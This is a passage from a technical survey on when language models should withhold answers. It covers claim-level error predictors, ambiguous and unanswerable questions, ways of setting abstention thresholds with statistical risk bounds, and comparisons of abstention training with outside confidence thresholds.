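| Ford died in 2004. | false (2006) | 0.81 |
| Rockefeller had been governor of Ohio. | false (New York) | 0.52 |

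The full answer has a risk of 33%. A threshold of 0.75 removes only the claim about Ohio, giving 83% coverage and 20% risk. A threshold of 0.85 also removes the wrong date of death, so coverage falls to 67% and risk to zero. A threshold of 0.90 also removes the true claim about Rockefeller without lowering the risk. A later section covers ways to choose a threshold that keeps the remaining risk below a limit.

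An imperfect predictor is much more useful for deleting individual claims than for withholding whole answers. If each claim contains one entity, a predictor that matches the LoRA probe on LongFact would remove, on average, 1.4 of the two false claims in the thirty-claim biography and 2.8 of the true ones. Coverage would be 86%, and risk would fall from 6.7% to 2.2%, although about two thirds of the deleted claims would be true. If the system instead withheld every answer that contained a flagged claim, and false alarms were independent, it would withhold 96% of the biographies in which all thirty claims are true.

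Obeso and colleagues tested only the whole-answer version, on the short questions in SimpleQA. Their system stopped writing and declined to answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without this threshold, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing the errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, a loss they consider too large for practical use.

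### Dependent claims, omissions and empty answers

Deleting a claim can change the meaning of the next one. Suppose the answer about Ford ended with "Rockefeller had been governor of Ohio. He held that post for almost 15 years." The second sentence is true of his time as governor of New York. But if the first sentence is deleted, "that post" seems to mean the vice presidency, and the second sentence misleads the reader. Rewriting each claim to stand alone prevents this, but the rewritten claim, "Rockefeller was governor of Ohio for almost 15 years", contains the original mistake and must be deleted too. A system that accounts for dependence between claims will therefore delete more than one that uses only the scores.

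Some errors have no single location. For example, a translation may use two different words for the same technical term, either of which would be fine by itself. The FACET system looks for such inconsistencies but leaves some out of its list of spans because they can't be tied to one place.

Omissions are harder still, since there are no words to flag. They are common in translation. When Tencent analyzed 5,000 translations by its previous model, 21% left something out or added something. One team in the 2025 competition marked omissions with an empty tag where the missing text belonged. This works because the translation can be compared with the source. A biography of Gerald Ford that never mentions his pardon of Nixon could pass every check on its claims, because those checks cover only what the biography says.

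Deleting claims also creates omissions, some of them dangerous. A medical answer might give a dose and then warn patients with kidney disease not to take the drug. If the predictor flags only the warning as likely wrong, the edited answer will give the dose without the warning.

Finally, a system can keep its risk low by writing very little. A threshold of 0.96 would reduce the answer about Ford to the date he took office. If a base model writes only "Ford was an American politician", its risk is zero and its coverage is 100%, because coverage counts only the claims the model wrote. Predictors designed to flag invented entities make this problem worse, because the names, dates and numbers they flag are often what the user asked for. Developers can detect the problem by also counting the true and relevant claims left in each answer. They can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting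 it. "Ford died in the 2000s" is true and gives the user more information than omitting the claim, but a user who needs the year still has to look it up.

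## Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

When a base model splits its probability evenly between two answers, it may lack the knowledge to choose, or the question may have two good answers. Most confidence scores don't distinguish these cases. They also fail to flag many questions that have no good answer, because base models often answer those confidently.

### Two readings of a 50/50 split

Suppose a base model gives "Nixon" and "Ford" a probability of 0.5 each on two questions:

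- *Who received a US presidential pardon on September 8, 1974?* Only Nixon is right, so the answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and the system should probably withhold it.
- *Who was president of the United States in 1974?* Nixon was president until August 9 and Ford was president afterward, so either name is right. The system should answer, ideally with both names.

MaxProb is 0.5 for both questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, is about 0.69 for both. A threshold on either score therefore can't separate the two questions.

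Baan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers read a model's probabilities in two ways. In the first reading, a probability is the chance that the model's answer is right, which calibration tests check over many questions at once. In the second reading, the probabilities describe how human answers vary, and researchers check them for each question separately:

f(k; x) = share of people who would give answer k to question x

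Here f(k; x) is the base model's probability for answer k. If half of all people would say Nixon was president in 1974 and half would say Ford, the 50/50 split is perfect under the second reading, but 0.5 is far too low under the first, since either answer is certain to be right.

Common explanations of calibration are ambiguous. Baan and colleagues discuss one of them, that an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the model's answer is right or that a person chooses that answer.

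The proposed error predictor would leave the base model's probabilities free to match the variation in answers to a question. But most datasets record only one answer per question, so the training data rarely show that variation.

### Why the probabilities can't settle it

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that no score calculated only from a model's distribution over answers can separate the two cases. They compare that distribution, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*:

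CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the true answers, which is high when many answers are good. KL(p* ‖ p) is the distance between the true distribution and the model's, which measures what the model doesn't know. The total is 0.69 for both questions, but it comes entirely from H(p*) for the question about the president and entirely from the distance for the question about the pardon.

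The same problem arises for any p over K answers. The true distribution could equal p, which makes the distance zero. It could also put all its probability on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, which makes the distance at least log K.

This also helps explain why uncertainty scores work fairly well on ordinary trivia questions. When only one answer is right, the distance is −log p(right answer). A model with high entropy can't give a high probability to any answer, including the right one, so the distance is always large. A model with low entropy can still be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if the model does well on average.

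Using several models doesn't solve the problem. If one model always answers "Nixon" and another always answers "Ford", they disagree completely, but the average of their predictions is exactly right for the question about the president.

Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods for estimating what a model doesn't know. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often facts occur together in text. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. On ambiguous questions like this, the methods' estimates were close to random.

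This test requires more of a model than selective answering does. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01 has a distance of 0.89 from the true distribution, which is worse than the undecided model's 0.69 in the pardon example, even though "Elsa" is a right answer.

The proof doesn't cover error predictors that also use the question's text or the base model's activations, so those predictors may still be able to tell the cases apart.

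### Several right answers and missing information

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes a controlled test with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, for example by asking about a language spoken "in that region" without naming the region. The grader counts a request for clarification on the third question as right and any definite answer as wrong.

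The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over five models. PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Confidence score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer or missing information | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
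| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores in the study did worse, on average, in the last three columns than in the first, but for opposite reasons. When a question has N equally good answers, a model that knows them all gives each a probability of 1/N. Its uncertainty is log N, so its right answers look like mistakes. When a question lacked necessary information, the models usually picked one interpretation and kept to it, and their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

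Llama 3.1 8B replied to 3.5% of the incomplete questions with a request for clarification, and the other four models did so on less than 1%. The prompt called for a short answer and nothing else, which probably made such requests less common.

The scores worsened most for the strongest models when questions had several right answers. The PRR of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295. But 4 of the 16 scores improved slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 did for Qwen 2.5 14B. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, while larger ones spread their probability over several.

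### Giving the error predictor an estimate of ambiguity

If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores misleading, an error predictor might do better with an estimate of how ambiguous each question is. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and a version of MaxProb. They used three datasets:

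- *AmbigQA* contains real search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not. One asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and accepts both "dyslexia" and "anagram".
- *TriviaQA* is mostly unambiguous. A language model labelled which questions lacked necessary information.
- *NCQA* contains yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

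The five base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B, a version of each trained to give more varied answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to handle ambiguity. The baseline error predictor was a small neural network that used either one of the six scores or all of them. With all six, its PRR for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA was 0.645 on unambiguous questions and 0.433 on ambiguous ones.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues added ambiguity in two ways. The *routing* predictor contains one network for unambiguous questions, E_u, and another for ambiguous ones, E_a. It weights their outputs by the estimated chance that the question is ambiguous, â:

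c = (1 − â) × E_u(scores) + â × E_a(scores)

The *penalty* predictor adjusts the baseline's confidence, c, to get a rejection score:

R = −c + λâ

λ sets the size of the adjustment, and the system withholds the answers with the highest R. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried an *oracle* version of each predictor, which replaces the estimate â with the true ambiguity label. The table shows PRR for Qwen3-14B.

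| Dataset and scores used | Baseline | Routing, estimated | Penalty, estimated | Routing, oracle | Penalty, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.471 | 0.446 |
| AmbigQA, all six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.537 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.761 | 0.673 | 0.671 |
| TriviaQA, all six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.778 |
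| NCQA, semantic entropy | 0.086 | 0.533 | −0.545 | 0.968 | 0.956 |
| NCQA, all six | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.967 | 0.973 |

On AmbigQA and TriviaQA, adding estimated ambiguity improved the error predictor by about 0.09 to 0.12 when it otherwise used only semantic entropy, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 when it already used all six scores. Developers who already combine several scores can therefore expect only a small improvement from adding it.

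The estimates often helped more than the true labels. This is surprising because the estimates detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a continuous estimate carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label.

Another possibility is that the estimates contained information about errors that had little to do with ambiguity, since the ambiguity predictor seems to have used activations as well as uncertainty scores. The results for the weakest score, a measure of mutual information, support this. On TriviaQA, routing with estimated ambiguity raised that score's PRR from 0.204 to 0.568, but routing with the true labels lowered it to 0.196.

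The large oracle gains on NCQA come from how the dataset defines a right answer. Of the 100 test questions, 82 were ambiguous, and both "yes" and "no" counted as right for those 82. The ambiguity label therefore revealed that the answer was right. A system that ranked those 82 answers first and put the other 18 in random order would have a PRR of about 0.94. On the 18 unambiguous questions, oracle routing with all six scores scored 0.264, below the baseline's 0.641.

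Ambiguity information didn't help every model. With all six scores, routing by estimated ambiguity changed Llama 3.1 8B's PRR on AmbigQA from 0.632 to 0.633, and the penalty lowered it to 0.620. The two models trained to give varied answers gained almost nothing on AmbigQA either. On NCQA, routing lowered the PRR of the varied-answer version of Llama from 0.539 to 0.296. NCQA has only 234 training questions, so both gains and losses on it are unreliable. The small gains on the other datasets may be overstated, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions on which they reported results.

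### Questions with no good answer

Some questions should not be answered directly. For example, "Why did Richard Nixon pardon Gerald Ford?" has a false premise, because Ford pardoned Nixon. Kamath and colleagues distinguish between questions that nobody could answer from the given passage and questions that a particular model would get wrong.

They tested whether their seven-feature error predictor could detect questions that the passage doesn't answer, using SQuAD 2.0, which mixes them with answerable ones. The system classified a question as unanswerable if its confidence score was below a threshold. Even with the best threshold, the error predictor reached an exact-match score of only 54.0, compared with 53.1 for MaxProb and 48.9 for a majority baseline, which treats every question the same.

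Training the base model on unanswerable questions made little difference to selective answering. The error predictor's AURC, multiplied by 100, was 18.38 with that training and 18.47 without it. Kamath and colleagues concluded that detecting unanswerable questions is a very different task from withholding answers to unfamiliar questions when they are likely to be wrong.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured this difference in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The first dataset, SelfAware, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Wagner compared a confidence score based on token probabilities with an answerability score from a probe on the model's activations. The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is typical.

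| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Output confidence separated right answers from the rest, but was similar for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The probe picked out unanswerable questions but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained without any wrong answers still grouped them with the right ones, so how Wagner labelled the training data doesn't fully explain this.

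Across the five models, classifiers trained on output confidence detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probes. But SelfAware's unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from its answerable ones, and a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87. The probes' high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would work on ordinary questions.

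CREPE is a harder and more realistic test, made up of questions people asked on Reddit. About a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. Wagner used 500 questions with false assumptions and 500 without.

| Way of detecting a false assumption | AUROC across five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
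| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

Classifiers trained on output confidence performed near chance, because the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as they answered sound ones. The activations contained more information, but far less than the SelfAware results suggested.

Other studies have found signs of answerability in activations. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes scoring answerability with a single direction in the activations. The strongest existing method did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but the single direction did better on others. Shifting the activations along this direction also made the model decline to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports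 that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem can be solved, even when the models go on to answer an unsolvable one.

A model told to look for false premises may also object to sound questions, so the instruction can't replace a way of detecting false premises. When Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B this instruction, it objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Using the instruction only when a probe gave a question a low answerability score reduced these figures to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of objections aimed at a real false premise rose from 56% to 75%. Some of those objections still gave the wrong correction.

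### One threshold or two

A system that scores both answerability and correctness can require an answer to pass a threshold on each. Wagner compared this rule with a threshold on either score alone and with a logistic regression that combined the two scores into one number. Under each rule, the system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give out at most 50% of its wrong answers. Wagner checked these limits on separate data with exact binomial bounds, which allow for chance in a small sample.

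The table shows the share of right answers that each rule kept on the test questions, and whether the rule passed the check.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence only | 0.31, passed | 0.41, failed |
| Answerability only | 0.44, passed | 0.35, passed |
| Learned combination | 0.81, passed | 0.47, failed |
| Two thresholds | 0.75, passed | 0.47, passed |

The test set contained only 16 right answers from Llama. A threshold on output confidence kept 5 of them (0.31), two thresholds kept 12 (0.75), and the learned combination kept 13 (0.81), so the best two rules differ by a single answer. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold rule passed the check in 68 of them and kept an average of 0.59 of the right answers.

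In Wagner's detailed results, the two-threshold rule and answerability alone both passed for the 14-billion-parameter model, although the abstract describes the two-threshold rule as the only one that did. No rule passed for Qwen 2.5 3B. For Gemma 2 2B, the learned combination passed and the two-threshold rule didn't. These results support using both kinds of information, but they don't establish that two thresholds work better than one learned score.

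A 50% limit on wrong answers is also very loose. Stricter limits failed for every model, partly because the data used for the check contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers per model.

### What a single score leaves out

A single confidence score can be enough to decide whether to answer, if it draws on the right information. The learned combination is one such score, and it did well for Llama. But a single score doesn't show why the system should withhold an answer, and the best response depends on the reason. It also can't support separate limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. Separate scores can do both, but each needs its own labels.

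| Situation | Useful response | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answer | Withhold it or look it up | Right or wrong |
| Several answers are right | Give one or list them | Right or wrong, judged against all acceptable answers |
| The question lacks necessary information | Ask the user to clarify | Whether the question needs clarification |
| The question has a false premise | Correct the premise | Whether the premise is false, and what is true instead |

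Correctness labels can be inconsistent for ambiguous or incomplete questions. AmbigQA accepts an answer that fits any reasonable interpretation of the question, while *Why Don't You Know?* marks every definite answer to an incomplete question wrong. An error predictor trained under the first rule would learn to classify answers as correct even when they are errors under the second rule. Developers need to choose a rule that suits their users before labelling.

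Producing labels for missing information also takes a lot of human work. When GPT-5 wrote incomplete questions for *Why Don't You Know?*, people had to edit 218 of the 592 and reject another 26. GPT-5 often removed either so much information that the question became meaningless or so little that one interpretation was still obvious.

Measuring how human answers vary is hard because it takes several people's answers to every question. Baan and colleagues note that researchers don't know how many answers are enough, or how to separate real disagreement from careless labelling. Even a large sample can mislead if it mixes groups with different views. If one group always answers "yes" and another group of the same size always answers "no", the combined 50/50 split describes neither group.

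## From a score to a decision to answer or withhold

A confidence score affects what users see only after developers set a threshold below which the system withholds its answer. They can calculate the threshold from the harm done by a wrong answer and by withholding an answer, which requires calibrated scores. They can also choose an acceptable error rate and search for a threshold that meets it, which requires only a labelled sample and scores that rank answers usefully.

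### A threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer is worth b points, a wrong answer costs c points, and withholding costs s points, perhaps because a person then has to look up the answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and withholding it is worth −s. Answering is therefore at least as good as withholding when

p ≥ (c − s) / (b + c)

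If a correct answer earns 1 point (b = 1), a wrong answer loses 9 (c = 9) and withholding loses none (s = 0), the threshold is 0.9. If withholding loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.8. If withholding loses as many points as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

Most papers give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for withholding one. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The penalty can also be derived from the threshold. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for tests that state a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and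 99 at 0.99.

The rule depends on the actual chance that an answer is right, so poor calibration can lose a lot of points. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose 9, and a withheld answer earn 0. If only 70% of the answers given a score of 0.9 by the predictor are right, answering in those cases loses an average of 2 points each time.

A calibrated score that ranks answers poorly rarely reaches a high threshold, because it doesn't separate the answers most likely to be correct from the rest. Terven and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.85 to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Only two answers passed with the base model's own score after calibration. With the trained error predictor, 20.9% of the answers passed, and 11.3% of those were wrong.

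### A threshold from a target error rate

To meet a target error rate, developers label a sample of answers as right or wrong, sort them by score, and find the lowest threshold at which the share of wrong answers among those above it stays within the target. The scores can be on any scale, because developers use the labels to measure the error rate above each threshold.

A target error rate and a cost rule can lead to different decisions even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 answers are each 98% likely to be right and 50 others are each 74% likely to be right. About 15 of the 150 will be wrong, so a system with a 10% target can give them all. A cost rule with a threshold of 0.9 would withhold the second group. The target limits only the average error rate, so safe answers can offset risky ones. If each mistake harms a different user, the cost rule is usually the better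 choice.

### Why the observed error rate is not a guarantee

Suppose 200 answers in the labelled sample pass a threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 5%, but the true risk may be higher. A system with a true risk of 7% would make 10 or fewer errors in about one in six such samples.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, allows for this luck. It is the value of R that solves

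P(10 or fewer errors in 200 answers, if the true risk is R) = 0.05

The solution is R = 8.3%. If the true risk were any higher, a sample this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. So developers can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 8.3%, but not that it is at most 5%.

A larger sample brings the bound closer to the observed rate. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, the bound is about 5.9%. Developers need at least 59 accepted answers to support a 5% limit, even if none of them is wrong.

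The Hoeffding bound is simpler but looser:

observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong, 0.05 in this example. For 10 errors in 200 accepted answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.7%. Supporting a 5% limit would take 600 accepted answers with no errors.

### Trying many thresholds

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold that developers chose before looking at the labels. In practice, they usually try many and keep the one that lets the model answer the most questions while appearing to meet the target. Any threshold can look safer than it is by chance, and this search favors those that do. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 64%. Neighboring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

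The simplest remedy is to choose a threshold on one labelled sample and test it once on a fresh one. Developers with only one sample can apply a *Bonferroni correction*. They fix a list of K thresholds in advance and compute each bound so that its chance of failing is at most δ/K. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ. With 101 thresholds, the bound for 10 errors in 200 answers rises from 8.3% to about 12%.

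*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this correction. Developers test the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. They can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the strictest threshold may leave too few answers to pass, which ends the search immediately.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by starting from ten different points and dividing the error chance among them. It used GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, and chose thresholds with about 2,850 labelled answers. For a target risk of 20%, coverage was 19.7% with the Bonferroni correction and 23.2% with the ten-start method. With a different prompt, the Bonferroni correction gave 16% coverage, but the ten-start method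 found no threshold. Neither method found a threshold for a 10% target under any of the three prompts.

### A confidence-interval method and its results

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) had already used binomial bounds in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* to control the risk of a system that can decline to answer. They found that exact-match labels made the system withhold too many answers, so they used labels based on meaning instead.

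Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple procedure that works with any confidence score:

1. Run the base model on a labelled sample, and record a score and a correctness label for each answer.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding bound on the risk.
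4. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

If the K candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and each risk bound has a failure probability of at most δ/K, the probability of returning a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target is at most δ.

They tested the method with semantic entropy on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, choosing a threshold on one half and measuring risk on the other. The table shows results for five of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper-Pearson bound. Coverage and risk are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

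| Base model | Error rate with no withholding | 5% target: splits with no threshold | 5% target: coverage | 5% target: risk | 10% target: coverage | 10% target: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 29.9% | 5.7% | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 4 of 100 | 39.0% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
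| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

At the 10% target, every split produced a threshold, and the average risk was within the limit for every model. The 5% target was much harder to meet. Accuracy alone doesn't determine coverage, since Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5 14B but could answer more questions at this target. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no threshold in any split at 5%, but with the Clopper-Pearson bound, four of the seven had one in every split.

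The proof doesn't fully cover these results. Dong and Shinnou used δ instead of δ/K in their experiments, which they justified by saying they were doing fixed-sequence testing. But fixed-sequence testing requires stopping at the first failure, and their published algorithm tries every score in the sample and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. The guarantee also limits how often individual splits exceed the target, and their averages don't show this.

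The few results above the target occurred where the method rarely found a threshold. For Vicuna 7B, it found a threshold in only one split, with a risk of 5.7%. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it found thresholds in 14 splits, with an average risk of 5.5%. When most samples can't support a target, the few that appear to support it are more likely to do so by luck. Developers should then check the threshold on fresh data before relying on it.

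### When the bound stops applying

All these bounds assume that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. The model, the prompt and the way the system generates answers must also stay the same, so changing any of them requires a new labelled sample.

Terven and colleagues show that a threshold can fail badly under domain shift. They calibrated their scores on TriviaQA and set a threshold of 0.65, which should keep the risk below 35% if the calibration holds. On new TriviaQA questions, the risk was 23.0% with the base model's own score and 16.2% with the trained error predictor. On NQ-Open, the same threshold gave risks of 63.2% and 45.7%, respectively.

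A binomial bound based on TriviaQA would not have bounded the error rate on the questions users actually ask. Labelling more TriviaQA answers would only have made the bound tighter for TriviaQA. Developers need labelled examples of users' questions, and they have to check the error rate again as those questions change.

### Withholding from outside or training the model to abstain

So far, the base model has always produced an answer and a separate step has decided whether to show it. In *abstention training*, developers instead teach the base model to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper compares the two approaches, tested three training methods:

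- *R-Tuning* trains the model on reference answers followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model first got the question right. An "unsure" reply counts as abstaining.
- *TruthRL* uses reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining.
- *UCPO* uses the same three outcomes but adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

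Such models are hard to compare because they answer different shares of the questions. In an example from the paper, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so these figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared risk at *matched coverage*, adjusting the outside threshold until the system answered as many questions as the abstention-trained model did.

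At a given coverage, a system can have fewer errors because it answers better or because it withholds the right answers to withhold. The paper separates these two effects:

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate and c is the coverage. A, the *answering ability*, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D, the *distinguishing ability* (also called rejection precision), is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

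Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. An outside threshold withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong, so D is 80%. Of the 70 answers given, 16 are wrong, so the risk is 22.9%. An abstention-trained model also withholds 30 answers, including 24 to questions the original model got wrong. Among the other 70, it corrects five of the original model's mistakes and spoils one right answer, which leaves 12 wrong answers and a risk of 17.1%. Its distinguishing ability is the same, so the whole improvement comes from A, the net gain of four right answers out of 70, or 5.7%.

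This is close to what the experiments found. The table shows averages over three models and three datasets, at the coverage of the TruthRL models.

| Method | Rejection precision (D) | Answering gain (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threshold on log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Outside threshold on P(True) | 74.8% | about 0 |
| Outside threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

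TruthRL seems much better at deciding when to abstain when it is compared with a threshold on log-probability, which was a very weak score here. Withholding at random gives a rejection precision equal to the original model's error rate, which averages about 55%, calculated from the paper's figures. The log-probability score used only the tokens of the final answer, and because the models reasoned before answering, those tokens may already have been nearly certain. Semantic entropy matched TruthRL's rejection precision, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

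### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If the advantage comes from better answers, developers could train the model only to answer correctly and use a separate threshold to decide when to withhold an answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then trained a probe on the new model's activations to produce the confidence score. The table shows average risk at each abstention-training method's coverage. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

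| Abstention-training method | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training followed by a probe had the lowest average risk in each comparison. Its risk was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 1.5 lower than TruthRL's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than a probe on the original model, which had no further training.

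The accuracy-trained model's lead over TruthRL is less secure. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower on average. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, its risk was 0.3 points higher. All three models are small by current standards, and the three datasets contain only short factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. The comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with frontier models, long answers or tasks with many steps.

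Training a model for accuracy can also make existing confidence scores less useful. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine settings, but often made Llama's log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking its answers. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training.

### Why trained abstention is hard to adjust

Developers can change coverage at any time by adjusting a threshold outside the model, but changing the coverage of a model trained to abstain may require retraining, and even that may not work. When Zhang and colleagues changed TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage moved by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, although by the cost rule the threshold should have risen from 0.25 to 0.75. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage stayed almost complete when abstaining scored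 −1, the same as a wrong answer. It dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little as the reward rose further.

Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the model answers with probability a, the training signal that changes this probability is proportional to

a × (1 − a)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's original behavior, but the penalty's corrective effect shrinks by the same factor. Once the model has almost stopped answering, training therefore does little to make it start again.

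The proof assumes that answering everything would lose points on average, and that the decision to answer depends on parameters shared between questions. Training that pushes the model to abstain on hard questions then affects easy ones too. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model began abstaining on questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

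Some common training methods also distort the penalty. They sample a group of responses to each question and rescale the rewards within the group. When answers are rare, a group contains at most one, and rescaling makes that answer's effect the same size regardless of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should lead to a threshold of 0.82, but here it acts like a penalty of 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Terven and colleagues point out a related problem when every response in a group is an answer. Under their scoring rule, changing the required confidence then shifts all the rewards equally. The comparison within the group cancels the shift, so the model learns nothing from the change.

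Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with the score

1 − (y − r)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the reported confidence. The average score is highest when r equals the true chance of being right. The system then applies the threshold only when it is in use. This returns the decision to an outside rule, where developers can adjust it.

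### The case for trained abstention

A model that abstains by itself doesn't need to generate extra answers or use a separate judge. This saves computation compared with semantic entropy, but very little compared with a probe, which adds almost none. Such a model also works when its users can't add a scoring step of their own.

Abstention training may also work better than an outside threshold when errors carry a high penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one penalty beat an outside threshold at high penalties. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. A developer with one fixed, high penalty might therefore benefit from training a model for it.

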